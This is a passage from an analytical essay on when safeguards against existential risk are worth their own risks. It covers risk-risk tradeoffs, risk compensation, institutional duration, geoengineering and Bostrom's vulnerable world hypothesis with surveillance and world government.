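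| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The benefit of prevention can be enormous, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that these conditions hold. Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how greater wisdom would make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Others hope to settle space, which would protect humanity from natural disasters such as asteroids. But Toby Ord puts the natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of one in six. A few settlements in the solar system might not survive a hostile AI or an engineered pandemic.

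Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries may leave the work to each other because everyone benefits from safety whether or not they pay for it. New safety technology may also be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection.

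These are good reasons to doubt that a safer era is coming, but even a small chance of one can make the benefit large. Suppose the risk per century has a 10% chance of falling to 0.01% after two centuries, and otherwise stays at 20% forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth about 16 centuries on average, nearly all of it from the possible safer era. At a 1% chance, it is worth about 1.7 centuries. Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires either high confidence that the danger will last or a decision rule that ignores small chances of a very long future.

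Persistent risk matters much less to people alive now. Someone with 40 years left would lose, on average, only about 4% of those years to a steady extinction risk of 20% per century. Thorstad accepts that some safeguards may be worth paying for because of their benefits to living people alone, the kind of case Jones tries to make.

### Safeguards that add a risk of their own

In Jones's model, more spending can only lower the risk. Growiec and Prettner let a planner buy complete safety, but they leave out the choice of how long to wait before building the AI, which Bostrom models separately. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a policy against one catastrophe can reduce the chance of another but never increase it. For example, a policy against nuclear terrorism might also prevent bioterrorism. Thorstad mentions that safety technology can be dangerous but doesn't include this in the formulas.

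A risk of failure can change the answers considerably. In the example with two catastrophes, suppose society adopts only the policy against the first, and this policy has a chance *q* of causing another catastrophe of the same size. Total welfare is then −(3 + 2*q*)/0.65, which is worse than doing nothing if *q* is above 12.5%. Above that level, society should reject the policy, even though it would prevent a certain catastrophe and probably not cause another. The policy's benefits only slightly exceeded its cost even without the risk of failure, and if it fails, the extra catastrophe hits people whom the second one has already made poor.

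The safeguard in the running example lowers the chance of extinction by two percentage points. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, that reduction is worth $200,000 to each living person. If the safeguard's 1% chance of permanent tyranny is as bad for them as a 1% chance of death, it subtracts $100,000, so they should pay up to $100,000 for the safeguard. But most people would probably rather live under a tyranny than die. If their remaining years under it would be half as good as in a good future, the risk of tyranny subtracts only $50,000, and the safeguard is worth $150,000.

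Leaving out later generations omits most of the harm of a permanent tyranny, because nearly everyone who would suffer under it has not yet been born. If those people are counted, *t* could exceed 1, in which case the same safeguard would have negative value. Jones treats his focus on living people as a cautious choice, since counting later generations raises the amount worth spending in his model. The choice is cautious only if the spending cannot itself cause a lasting catastrophe.

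## When a dangerous safeguard is still worth having

A cost-benefit test can cover a safeguard that might cause a catastrophe, as long as people count that danger among its costs. The running example does this for one set of numbers. The general version uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance of the threatened catastrophe if nobody adopts the safeguard.
- *e* is the share of that chance that the safeguard removes.
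- *L* is the loss if the threat strikes.
- *q* is the chance of catastrophe that the safeguard adds.
- *M* is the loss if the safeguard fails in that way.
- *c* is the sure cost.

A person who maximizes expected value should adopt the safeguard if

$$e \times p \times L > q \times M + c.$$

In the running example, *p* is 3%, *e* is two thirds, *q* is 1% and *L* is 1. Tyranny is worth −*t* and a good future is worth 1, so *M* is 1 + *t*. The condition becomes 0.02 > 0.01(1 + *t*) + *c*, which simplifies to the original limit, *c* < 0.01(1 − *t*).

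If the sure cost is negligible, the condition is simpler:

$$\frac{e \times p}{q} > \frac{M}{L}.$$

The left side is the number of catastrophes averted for each one caused, and the right side is how many times worse the caused catastrophe is than the averted one. In the running example, the safeguard averts two catastrophes for each one it causes, so it is worth having only if tyranny is at most twice as great a loss as extinction.

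Airbags have killed people, but they have saved many more. According to 1997 US government figures cited by Wiener (1998) in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19 drivers, or about 79 saved for each one killed. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, a ratio of about five. Someone who thinks a child's death is twice as great a loss as an adult's should still want both kinds of airbag.

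Graham and Wiener call this kind of comparison risk tradeoff analysis in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). The target risk is the one a policy aims to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one it increases. Wiener compares regulators to doctors, whose treatments also do harm. A study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York found that care injured patients in 3.7% of stays and killed them in about 0.5%. Those figures leave out everyone whom treatment saved, so by themselves they don't show that people should avoid hospitals. Wiener therefore rejects both "do no harm" and ignoring side effects. He wants regulators to maximize the difference between the risk they remove and the risk they add.

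### What moves the verdict

Suppose *t* is 0.5 and the certain loss is 0.1% of the good future. The left side of the test is then 0.02 and the right side is 0.016, so the safeguard passes. The table shows how far each quantity would have to change, with the others fixed, for the safeguard to fail.

| Quantity | Starting value | The safeguard fails the test if it is |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of the threat | 3% | below 2.4% |
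| *e*, share averted | 67% | below 53% |
| *L*, loss from the threat | 1 | below 0.8 |
| *q*, added failure risk | 1% | above 1.27% |
| *M*, loss from failure | 1.5 | above 1.9 |
| *c*, sure cost | 0.1% | above 0.5% |

A 20% fall in *p*, *e* or *L* is enough to reverse the verdict, and so is a 27% rise in *q* or *M*. The sure cost would have to rise fivefold, and budgets are rarely that wrong. The same percentage error in *p*, *e* or *L* has the same effect on the result, so the least certain estimates matter most. In the earlier version of the example with unknown probabilities, the threat ranged from 0.5% to 10%, and the failure risk ranged fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%. *M* may be even less certain, since it depends on moral views as well as facts.

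Regulators often study the risk they are trying to reduce much more carefully than the risks their safeguards might create. Wiener blames divided responsibilities, selective attention to certain hazards, pressure from vocal interest groups and the effort it takes to analyse side effects. An agency responsible for preventing one disaster has little reason to look hard for others it might cause.

The largest acceptable failure risk is (*epL* − *c*)/*M*. If failure would be ten times as bad, the acceptable risk is a tenth as large. Price (2023) similarly argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price was criticizing commentators who dismiss existential risks from AI, but the principle applies just as well to people who dismiss the dangers of a safeguard.

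A safeguard that passes the test can still be too big. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, political scientist Scott Sagan warned after the attacks of September 11, 2001 that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. One fault may defeat several layers of protection at once, guards may leave the work to each other, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three mechanisms.

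Suppose there is a 10% chance that thieves will attack a site. Each guard independently stops half of all attacks, but has a 0.2% chance of being a thief. The chance of a theft is then about 5.2% with one guard, 1.3% with five and 2.0% with ten. Ten guards are much better than none, but adding the last five increases the risk.

### Compared with what?

*q* is the increase in the chance of the second catastrophe, not its total chance once the safeguard exists. Suppose the safeguard raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 0.4% to 1%. Then *q* is 0.6%, and a free safeguard is worth having for *t* up to 2.33 instead of 1. In Wiener's more ordinary example, workers who clean up toxic waste sites risk their lives, but they would face some danger in other jobs too, so only the difference counts against the clean-up.

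*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) discusses technologies that would greatly improve human life if they worked but could end civilization if they didn't. In one example, an artificial general intelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone, while humanity without it has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Baum leaves open whether anyone should launch it. The answer also depends on how much a successful AI would reduce the other dangers. If it would remove them all, launching it lowers the chance of extinction from 60% to 50%. If it would only halve them, the chance of extinction rises to 65%, which is 50% plus half of 30%. The risk is the same either way if a successful AI would cut the other dangers from 60% to 20%.

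The baseline also depends on what else people could do. Baum points out that a desperate society has more reason to gamble, so reducing poverty or environmental damage makes a dangerous technology less attractive. If such measures lowered the baseline from 60% to 40%, an AI with a 50% chance of killing everyone would no longer be worth launching as protection against extinction, even if it would otherwise eliminate every other extinction risk. Other people's plans matter too, so Bostrom can argue that a careful project is worth its dangers if it prevents a reckless one.

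The threat may also turn out not to be real. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the threat in the running example is real, and a 10% chance of extinction if it is. The overall chance of extinction is still 3%, so the conclusion doesn't change. But the safeguard can fail whether or not the threat is real, and in seven out of ten cases where it leads to tyranny, the threat was not real.

If people could first find out whether the threat was real, and build the safeguard only if it was, *q* would fall from 1% to 0.3% and the limit on *t* would rise from 1 to about 5.7. For this reason, Sagan and Ostro advised searching for asteroids before developing deflection. Waiting is one source of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, but it works only if the warning leaves enough time to build the safeguard.

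### When the threat and the failure share a cause

Estimates of *e* often assume that the safeguard will be working normally when the threat strikes. But suppose half of the 3% extinction risk comes from wars that would also disable the safeguard. The safeguard then removes one percentage point of risk instead of two, and even a free safeguard isn't worth having if tyranny is worse than extinction.

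A shared cause can also make a safeguard's failure less harmful. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if the safeguard would kill everyone only in a war that was going to kill everyone anyway, its failure adds no extinction risk and *q* is zero. Analysts who estimate the two risks separately and subtract one from the other can therefore overestimate or underestimate the safeguard's value.

Baum's main example is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. If people stopped replacing the particles, temperatures would rise rapidly towards the level they would have reached without geoengineering. Competent operators would not normally stop, but a war or pandemic might force them to. The sudden warming would then hit a population that the first disaster had already weakened. Baum calls this a double catastrophe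 and thinks it could cause human extinction.

Baum cites an estimate that nuclear war has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening each year. That comes to 10% to 63% over a century. If there were a 5% chance that the rebound in temperature then prevented any recovery, a century of geoengineering would have a failure risk of roughly 0.5% to 3%. An analyst who considered only whether the operators were honest and competent would miss nearly all of that risk. He adds that nuclear war becomes virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. At the lower rate, though, its chance is only 39% after 500 years.

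Baum also suggests that if civilization could endure ordinary warming but not the rebound, it might be best to avoid geoengineering, no matter how painful the warming or how unlikely the rebound. This goes too far. Suppose ordinary warming will certainly reduce the value of a good future by 1%, and geoengineering would prevent half of that loss. Geoengineering is then worth a failure risk of up to 0.5%. The acceptable risk is lower if the future is so long that warming reduces its value by a smaller percentage, but it never reaches zero.

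Cutting greenhouse gas emissions reduces both ordinary warming and the rebound if geoengineering stops. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls such options "risk-superior moves". Another example is putting children in the back seat and adjusting the airbag to the passenger, which protects both children and adults, whereas weaker airbags would save children but protect adults less. Before asking whether a dangerous safeguard passes the test, people should look for a version that lowers *q* without lowering *e*.

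### Whether safety invites risk

People who feel protected may take more risks. Suppose a safeguard leads them to behave in ways that raise the original threat by a fraction *k*. The share of the threat that the safeguard averts is then no longer *e* but

$$1 - (1 - e)(1 + k).$$

In the running example, a 50% increase in the underlying threat lowers the share averted from two thirds to one half, and the limit on *t* falls from 1 to 0.5. The limit reaches zero if the threat doubles, and the safeguard averts nothing if the threat triples. A safeguard that removes 90% of a threat is much more robust, since the threat would have to become ten times as large to cancel the benefit.

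Levees are the classic example of a safeguard that can backfire, because people build more houses behind them and then suffer more when a large flood gets through. Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of effects like this. They counted 69.6% as conclusive evidence that protection had backfired, while only 5.4% reported that the effect was absent or had been reduced. But 42.9% of the studies looked only at exposure, such as the number of people or buildings in the protected area. Fusinato and colleagues point out that this isn't enough to show the effect, because it leaves out how well people can cope. More houses behind a levee may also be part of its benefit, since people can now use land that was too dangerous before.

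Evidence from health research is much less worrying. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020) summarizes systematic reviews of bicycle and ski helmets, drugs and circumcision to prevent HIV, and vaccination against the virus that causes cervical cancer. None found good evidence that people became more reckless. In six randomized trials of face masks, people who received masks didn't wash their hands less often. Reports of extra risk-taking come more often from observational studies, which are more prone to bias.

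Some of those studies do find an effect, however. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and went to restaurants more. They couldn't tell whether this raised or lowered transmission overall. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* describes risk compensation as "at best partial".

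Competing companies and governments may respond more strongly to a safeguard than people wearing masks do, because taking more risk can win them a prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A safeguard that made the technology somewhat safer could therefore lead firms to resume a race they had stopped out of fear.

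How others respond also depends on the details of the policy. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a weak safety standard can backfire if it covers only the companies that adapt a general-purpose AI for particular uses. In the same model, suitable standards for both those companies and the AI's creators improve the product's safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that making computing power cheaper can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing. These results are theoretical, so they show that *k* could be large but not that it is.

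### How long the safeguard lasts

So far *p* and *q* have been totals, but both build up over time. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose a threat lasts 50 years, and an institution lowers its hazard rate by 0.07 percentage points. Over the whole period it averts about

$$50 \times 0.07 = 3.5$$

percentage points of risk. Suppose also that the institution has a 0.02% chance per year of causing a catastrophe itself, and that this danger continues for as long as the institution exists. After 175 years the added risk is also 3.5 points, and if the two catastrophes are equally bad, the gain is gone.

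The table shows the running total in percentage points. The last column counts each point of failure risk twice, which is right if *M* is twice *L*.

| Years in place | Risk averted | Failure risk | Net gain if *M* = *L* | Net gain if *M* = 2*L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 175 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 300 | 3.5 | 6.0 | −2.5 | −8.5 |

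The best time to close the institution is when the threat ends, whether the institution's failure would be as bad as the threat or twice as bad. If failure were more than three and a half times as bad, the institution would do more harm than good even while the threat lasted.

Closing the institution on time can matter as much as running it safely. If it lasts 200 years, its failure risk is 4 points and it does net harm. Halving its yearly hazard would lower that risk to 2 points, while closing it after 50 years would lower it to 1. Getting the risk down to 1 point over the full 200 years would require cutting the yearly hazard by three quarters.

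*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that nobody can leave, and argues that greater benefits can't make up for it. That is a good reason to worry about a permanent institution, since a 0.02% annual risk of failure adds up to a 50% chance after about 3,500 years. It is a much weaker objection to an institution that closes after 50 years with a total failure risk of 1%. If the threat is also permanent, going without the institution leads to ruin too, because the extra risk of 0.07% a year adds up to a 50% chance in about 1,000 years.

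Often nobody knows whether a threat has ended. Keeping the institution for another year adds 0.02 points of risk whether or not the threat remains, and removes 0.07 points if it does. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the institution is worth keeping as long as the chance that the threat remains is above 0.02/0.07, or about 29%. If the institution's failure would be twice as bad as the catastrophe it guards against, that threshold rises to about 57%.

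Wiener recommends that regulators review their rules at regular intervals, such as every five or ten years, and check for harmful side effects as well as the intended benefits. Reviewers would struggle to judge the institution's own safety, though. An institution with a 0.02% annual risk of catastrophic failure has a 99% chance of getting through 50 years without one, and an institution with five times that risk still has a 95% chance. A clean record therefore provides very little evidence about which risk level is correct, and reviewers would have to rely on near misses, abuses of power and whether the threat still exists.

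They also need the power to close it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time, because the government would have no rival states and could use AI to entrench itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a long moratorium on AI would need centralized control of computing, which would create a major risk of authoritarian control. If there is a 10% chance that nobody can close the institution after 50 years and it lasts for a thousand, the failure risk rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which cancels more than two thirds of the net gain. A chance of about one in seven would cancel all of it.

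Some safeguards are dangerous to stop even when people can stop them. Stopping geoengineering suddenly would cause the rebound that makes it risky, and Baum notes that global warming could last for centuries or millennia. If a plan uses such a safeguard for only 50 years, *q* has to include the danger of stopping it.

### False precision

Critics have long suspected that comparing risks is a way to avoid doing anything about them. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of Graham and Wiener's book, describes how environmentalists came to see risk analysis as an obstacle to regulation. Carol Browner, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Clinton, removed risk from its list of guiding principles. More recent critics worry that such comparisons favour whatever is easy to measure and leave out ethics.

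Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener (2026) reply to these criticisms in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, which discusses cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. They argue that a good analysis compares many options, including emissions cuts and adaptation, and accounts for political dangers that are hard to quantify. It can also cover who bears each risk. They add that risk-risk analysis isn't a decision rule and doesn't require a single measure of value. This is a good defence of comparing risks in general, but it doesn't cover the condition at the start of this section, which is a decision rule and puts every loss on one scale.

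That condition does less harm if people use it to find out what they would have to believe. Given the wide ranges for the threat and the failure risk, the safeguard could avert anywhere from 0.07 to 67 catastrophes for each one it causes. Reporting both ends of that range makes it clear that the evidence doesn't settle whether the safeguard is worth having, which multiplying two best guesses would hide. A wide margin is also much more convincing than a narrow one. The figures for driver-side airbags could be wrong by a factor of ten and still support them, but even a modest error could overturn a ratio of two.

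*Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) is a good example of how to report a weak result. Baum judges that using nuclear explosives against asteroids would probably increase risk overall, and says he has low confidence in this.

### Rights

A more basic objection is that some harms are wrong to cause even when the benefits outweigh them. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that calculations cannot settle every policy, though they are indispensable for exposing inconsistencies. Its example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, the subject of the strange-matter fears. If the experiment were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, nobody would allow it, whatever its scientific benefits. But 120 is also the expected number of deaths over ten years if six billion people face a risk of two in a billion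 per year, the limit in the collider's early safety analysis. A risk that high should therefore be unacceptable too.

This argument is convincing for the collider but less so for safeguards. The collider's main benefit was knowledge, while a safeguard saves lives. Governments require airbags that they know will kill some people, because airbags save many more. An existential safeguard also protects the same living people it endangers, so in the running example, anyone who would rather live under a tyranny than die has a selfish reason to accept the safeguard.

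However, later generations would bear most of the harm of a permanent tyranny, and they can't agree to the risk. It may also matter morally that people would have caused the tyranny but only failed to prevent the extinction.

To account for this, the condition can multiply *qM* by a weight *w*, which measures how much worse it is to cause a catastrophe than to allow an equally bad one. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, a free safeguard in the running example passes if *w* is below 2. At *t* = 0.5, it passes only if *w* is below about 1.33. Someone who thinks causing a catastrophe is ten times worse should insist on a safeguard that averts more than ten equally bad catastrophes for each one it causes. But no finite weight can represent an absolute right against such risks, which would rule out even a safeguard that averted a thousand catastrophes for each one it caused.

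## Preventive policing and world government as safeguards

Some safeguards would protect people against many threats at once. Worldwide surveillance could stop a terrorist whose method nobody had foreseen, and a world government could prevent wars and arms races. Both could also fail by producing the permanent tyranny in the running example. Bostrom makes the best-known argument for them in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

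### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines an alternative history in which they are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He can't keep this secret for long. If he explains the danger to his colleagues, he spreads the idea, and if he doesn't, they have little reason to stop publishing. A government could close every physics department, but the students would try to work out why. In the optimistic version, the government confiscates glass and batteries, though probably only after several cities have been destroyed, and enforces the ban with informants, police raids and constant monitoring. In the pessimistic version, factions fight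 nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
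2. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

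This threshold is well below an existential catastrophe. Bostrom chose it because people who dislike surveillance might still accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. But the low threshold matters if the safeguard could end in permanent tyranny. Suppose one devastation in ten leads to a permanent collapse, and humanity recovers from the others with little long-term loss. Permanent tyranny would then be about ten times as bad as a devastation is on average, even if it is no worse than extinction. By the general condition for a dangerous safeguard, surveillance would have to avert more than ten devastations for each permanent tyranny it caused.

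### Why only extreme measures protect in general

Easy nukes are one of four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom describes. In another, a new weapon could give states a strong reason to strike first. In a third, billions of people could each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. In the last, an experiment with a hidden danger could accidentally destroy civilization.

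Stopping technological development would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing. Bostrom thinks this would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would stagnate permanently. Slowing only the most dangerous research is more realistic, but it mostly delays the danger.

Changing people's motives wouldn't achieve much either, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization. If that number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 and 100,000, halving the number of willing people lowers the chance of devastation by only about 6 percentage points. Bostrom similarly estimates a reduction of 5 or 10 percent.

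Preventive policing deals with individuals and global governance deals with states, but some threats require both. If a single release of an engineered virus could kill billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everyone else exposed.

Preventive policing would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which is at least 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If each of 8,000 could destroy one city of a million, the police would have to stop about 85% of them to keep the deaths below 15% of humanity. If each could instead kill everyone, the police would have to stop them all, and even a one in 100,000 chance of each plotter getting through would leave about an 8% chance that at least one did.

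Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI flags suspicious behaviour to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. If this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP, and savings from lower crime might exceed the cost.

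False accusations would be a bigger problem. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. In a world of 8 billion people, keeping the number that low would require a test that wrongly accuses only one person in 10,000. A test that wrongly accused 1% of people would accuse 80 million.

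Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis is a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that this reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But he says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments".

### Whether the threat is real

The economist Robin Hanson objects to that omission in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that if Bostrom looks for unnoticed benefits of governance, someone should also look for unnoticed harms. Hanson finds it hard to weigh extreme scenarios that favour more governance against ones that favour less, and he worries that planning around either kind leads to bad policy, much as lawyers say that unusual cases make bad law.

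Hanson also says he has never seen data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of weapon lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons are about as deadly per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and heavy weapons need large support teams.

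This is good evidence against the idea that the danger has been growing steadily, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which could arrive without any earlier trend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there. Once the inhabitants understand enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and start a fire that burns across the planet. A chart of the damage done by individuals would be flat until that day. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example shows how a simple "recipe for ruin" could stay hidden until people understood the science.

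Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as it is. Neither can be tested in the usual way, because the clearest evidence for a vulnerable world would be the disaster itself. Nielsen suspects that people's opinions depend heavily on their training, since physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce shocking results and economists have not. He takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but is extremely reluctant to accept his remedy, and suspects that there are other solutions.

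One alternative is to rely on technological progress, which also produces defences. Better vaccines and protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic without anyone watching every laboratory. Faster progress could also make people safer. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and the defence against it in 30, with a 2% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is about 18%. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks from ten years to five and the risk falls to about 10%.

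This argument requires every danger to have a defence, and people to put each defence into use as quickly as they invent it. Faster research doesn't shorten the ten years a vaccine might take to reach everyone. Bostrom also thinks there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons. And if the first use of a technology destroys civilization, developing a defence sooner afterwards wouldn't help.

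Another alternative is to identify the black balls in the urn before drawing. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show people which ones to avoid. He admits that the map would be dauntingly complex, but points out that experts have often called things impossible shortly before someone did them. A more serious problem is that the map would also help anyone who wanted to use the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk in this way.

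Bostrom also suggests narrower safeguards. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own synthesis machines, and some laboratories could run background checks on their staff. He warns that such measures cover only some threats, and perhaps only for a while. But a tyrant could make very little use of them, so even a modest reduction in risk could justify them.

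### A system on standby

Asteroid deflection can wait until someone finds a threatening object, but Bostrom thinks a black ball might give only hours or days of warning, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

He accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which somebody only has to switch the system on to gain total control. He quotes Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and people acting out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence could later turn them against the public.

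Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might still lower the overall risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse project begun in a crisis. Suppose the careful project has a 1% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, and the crisis project would have a 10% chance. If the careful project makes the crisis project unnecessary, it lowers the overall risk as long as the crisis project would otherwise have had more than a 10% chance of being started.

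However, a crisis might also corrupt the careful project. If a crisis would turn that system into a permanent tyranny 5% of the time, the careful project helps only if the chance of a crisis is above 20%. If a crisis would do so 10% of the time, the careful project only adds to the risk. The risk could easily be that high, since frightened leaders would already have the cameras in place. Bostrom also concedes that a well-run system might inspire other governments to build copies without the same democratic safeguards. His argument is sound, but it depends on the careful system resisting abuse in a crisis, when people would most want to switch it on.

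Dividing control of the system is one way to make it more resistant to takeover. Under what Bostrom calls structured transparency, several independent keyholders would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they needed. The table is based on an assumed 20% chance that a tyrant gains control of any one keyholder and a 95% chance that each keyholder responds in time to a real emergency.

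| Who must agree | Chance that a tyrant can use the system | Chance that it works in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 20% | 95% |
| Any three of five | 5.8% | 99.9% |
| All five | 0.03% | 77% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree gives more protection than relying on one, with less risk of abuse. Requiring all five makes abuse very unlikely but gives up a lot of protection. But these figures apply only if the keyholders are independent. If there is a 5% chance that one party or coup captures all of them together, no rule can bring the risk of abuse below 5%.

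Formal safeguards can also fail without a coup. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, finds recurring features that help authoritarian control, including gaps in oversight and users who don't follow the rules. It also lists purely symbolic safeguards among the characteristics of authoritarianism that such systems can further. The recurring features don't depend on the type of regime or on especially advanced AI, so a surveillance system wouldn't be safe just because it started in a democracy.

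Nielsen is more hopeful that surveillance can be designed well. He points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, and that abuses by large technology companies have been much rarer than he would have predicted in 2000. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while detecting catastrophic risks. Past systems have mostly lacked outside oversight, competition, and a division of work among people with different motives, so he sees plenty of room for improvement. But he says that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, and competition would be especially hard to maintain in a system that has to cover the whole world.

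Bostrom's last reply is that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Anyone who follows maximin must reject this if tyranny is worse than extinction. Someone who maximizes expected value would need numbers to decide, and Bostrom gives none for the risk of tyranny. He also says that one dominant superpower would be a sufficient safeguard if it could impose protection on everyone else. This would presumably be more likely to end in tyranny than a federation that countries had joined freely.

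### Whether oppression creates the threat

Surveillance could also increase the number of people it is meant to stop. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Stricter surveillance could then produce more people who want to destroy everything, which would seem to justify even stricter surveillance.

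His evidence is the novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it would have to be very large to defeat an effective system. If the police stop 99% of plots, the number of plotters has to grow a hundredfold before as many plots succeed as would without surveillance. Bostrom's reasoning about the number of willing destroyers also applies here, since if halving the group makes little difference, so does doubling it.

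The effect is more worrying among the people who run the system. In the novel, the military recruits Ye to work at a secret base, and she sends her message from there. Bostrom would have both AI and humans monitor the officers, but the people at the top would still be hard to check. Ćirković does grant that if we are unlucky enough, something like the High-tech Panopticon could prove necessary.

### How a world state could make tyranny last

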